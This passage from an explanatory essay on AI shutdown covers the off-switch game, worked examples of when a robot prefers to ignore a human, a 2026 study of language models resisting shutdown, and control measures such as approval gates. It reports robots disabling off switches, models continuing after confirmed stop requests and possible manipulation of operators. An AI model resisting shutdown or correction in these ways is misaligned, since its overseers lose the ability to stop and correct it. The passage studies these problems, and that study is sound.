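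Knowing whether things are getting better or worse is enough for chill optimisation only as long as people can reverse its mistakes. Suppose true utility is 6 and the loss would reduce it to 0. Under the S-shaped version of true utility, which ranks all states the same way, going from 6 to 6.1 adds only 0.00023, while the loss subtracts about 0.498. A round is then worth running only if p is below about 1 in 2,100. Two judges could therefore agree on the ranking of every state and still disagree by a factor of 35 about how much risk to accept.

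Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives examples of irreversible changes an AI agent might make, including using up a non-renewable resource, permanently changing people's preferences and causing human extinction. A change in preferences is especially awkward for a stopping rule, because whoever judges the outcome may approve of it only because their preferences have changed. Where losses like these are possible, people need to stop the optimiser before the step that causes them. Karwowski and colleagues' rule does this if its bound is correct. Otherwise, someone has to approve each risky step.

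### The off-switch game

An optimiser whose final objective is the proxy has a reason to avoid being stopped. In the two-feature example, a robot that values only happiness loses 0.66 units of happiness if the judge stops the first run at the peak of true utility, and the fall in beauty doesn't matter to the robot.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose giving the robot a different objective. It should maximise the human's utility while being uncertain what that is. In their model, the robot is considering an action that would give the human an unknown utility U, and it has three options:

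- Act without asking, which gives the human U.
- Switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, for a utility of U, or switches the robot off, for a utility of 0.

Suppose the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then always produces the better of U and 0, so the robot can never gain by disabling its off switch. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is

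Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

P is the probability the robot assigns to an event, and E is the expected value under the robot's beliefs. The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking.

Neth illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and her average utility when she does is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

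If Rob is more confident and expects a utility between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still slightly better, but a small chance of human error reverses this. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

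| Rob's range for Alice's utility | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is the expected loss in utility if the human overruled at random. With an error-free human and μ = 1, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces Δ from 0.083 to 0.004. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to ignore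 the human if it expects the human to make mistakes.

This could become a problem in repeated rounds of stopping and rebuilding. Each verdict gives the robot information about true utility, so its uncertainty shrinks while the judge keeps making mistakes. The robot therefore likely has the least incentive to accept a stop late in the process. Keeping it permanently uncertain would not solve this, because an under-confident robot is ineffective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They also note that if the robot can learn about U in other ways, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

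A robot that knows better than an error-prone human may be right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Neth accepts that ignoring the human can be rational, and that it is reasonable if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make robots safe even when people can't specify the right objective, and specifying the right initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some agents may not value learning about human preferences at all, for example if they give special weight to the worst outcomes and the evidence could mislead them.

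This weakens the claim that accepting shutdown is the easier problem. The claim is still plausible, because accepting shutdown is one property of a system, whereas optimal proxy change needs a suitable proxy in every state. But if people try to secure that property by making the system uncertain about their preferences, they again face much of the difficulty of specifying those preferences.

### Whether current models accept a stop

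*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software work and tested how seven recent language models responded. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests on three sets of tasks, they failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases. Most models complied less often in smaller tests where they could not check. The models that stopped most readily for real requests also tended to stop for fake ones hidden in the files they were reading.

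Much of the resistance may therefore come from doubt about who is asking. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly argues that the earlier evidence of resistance is limited, and notes that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in some tests. But doubt cannot explain every case, because some models in the newer study carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, citing unfinished work. The study measured only how models respond to a request, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant.

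### Where people can still stop in time

Training a language model before release usually meets all three conditions. People can pause the run at each check for as long as they need, and they can restore a saved copy. They can stop the run without the model's cooperation by ending the training program. Most of the reward-model experiments described earlier took place in this setting. The conditions are less likely to hold if the model can act outside the training environment, for example by sending messages or spending money.

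Small trials can create similar conditions elsewhere. A school district can try a new timetable in a few schools for one term, and a government can limit a subsidy to a hundred businesses and reserve the right to change its terms. If the trial goes badly, the harm is small and fewer people have a stake in continuing. But a trial's success can be misleading. The heat subsidy looked affordable for its first two years because few businesses had joined. People therefore need to keep checking a scheme as they expand it.

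Once an AI agent is at work, people can let it take reversible steps freely and require approval for the rest. A coding agent, for example, could freely edit a copy of a program but would need permission to delete the only copy of a customer's data. People also need a way to cut off the agent's access that does not depend on its cooperation.
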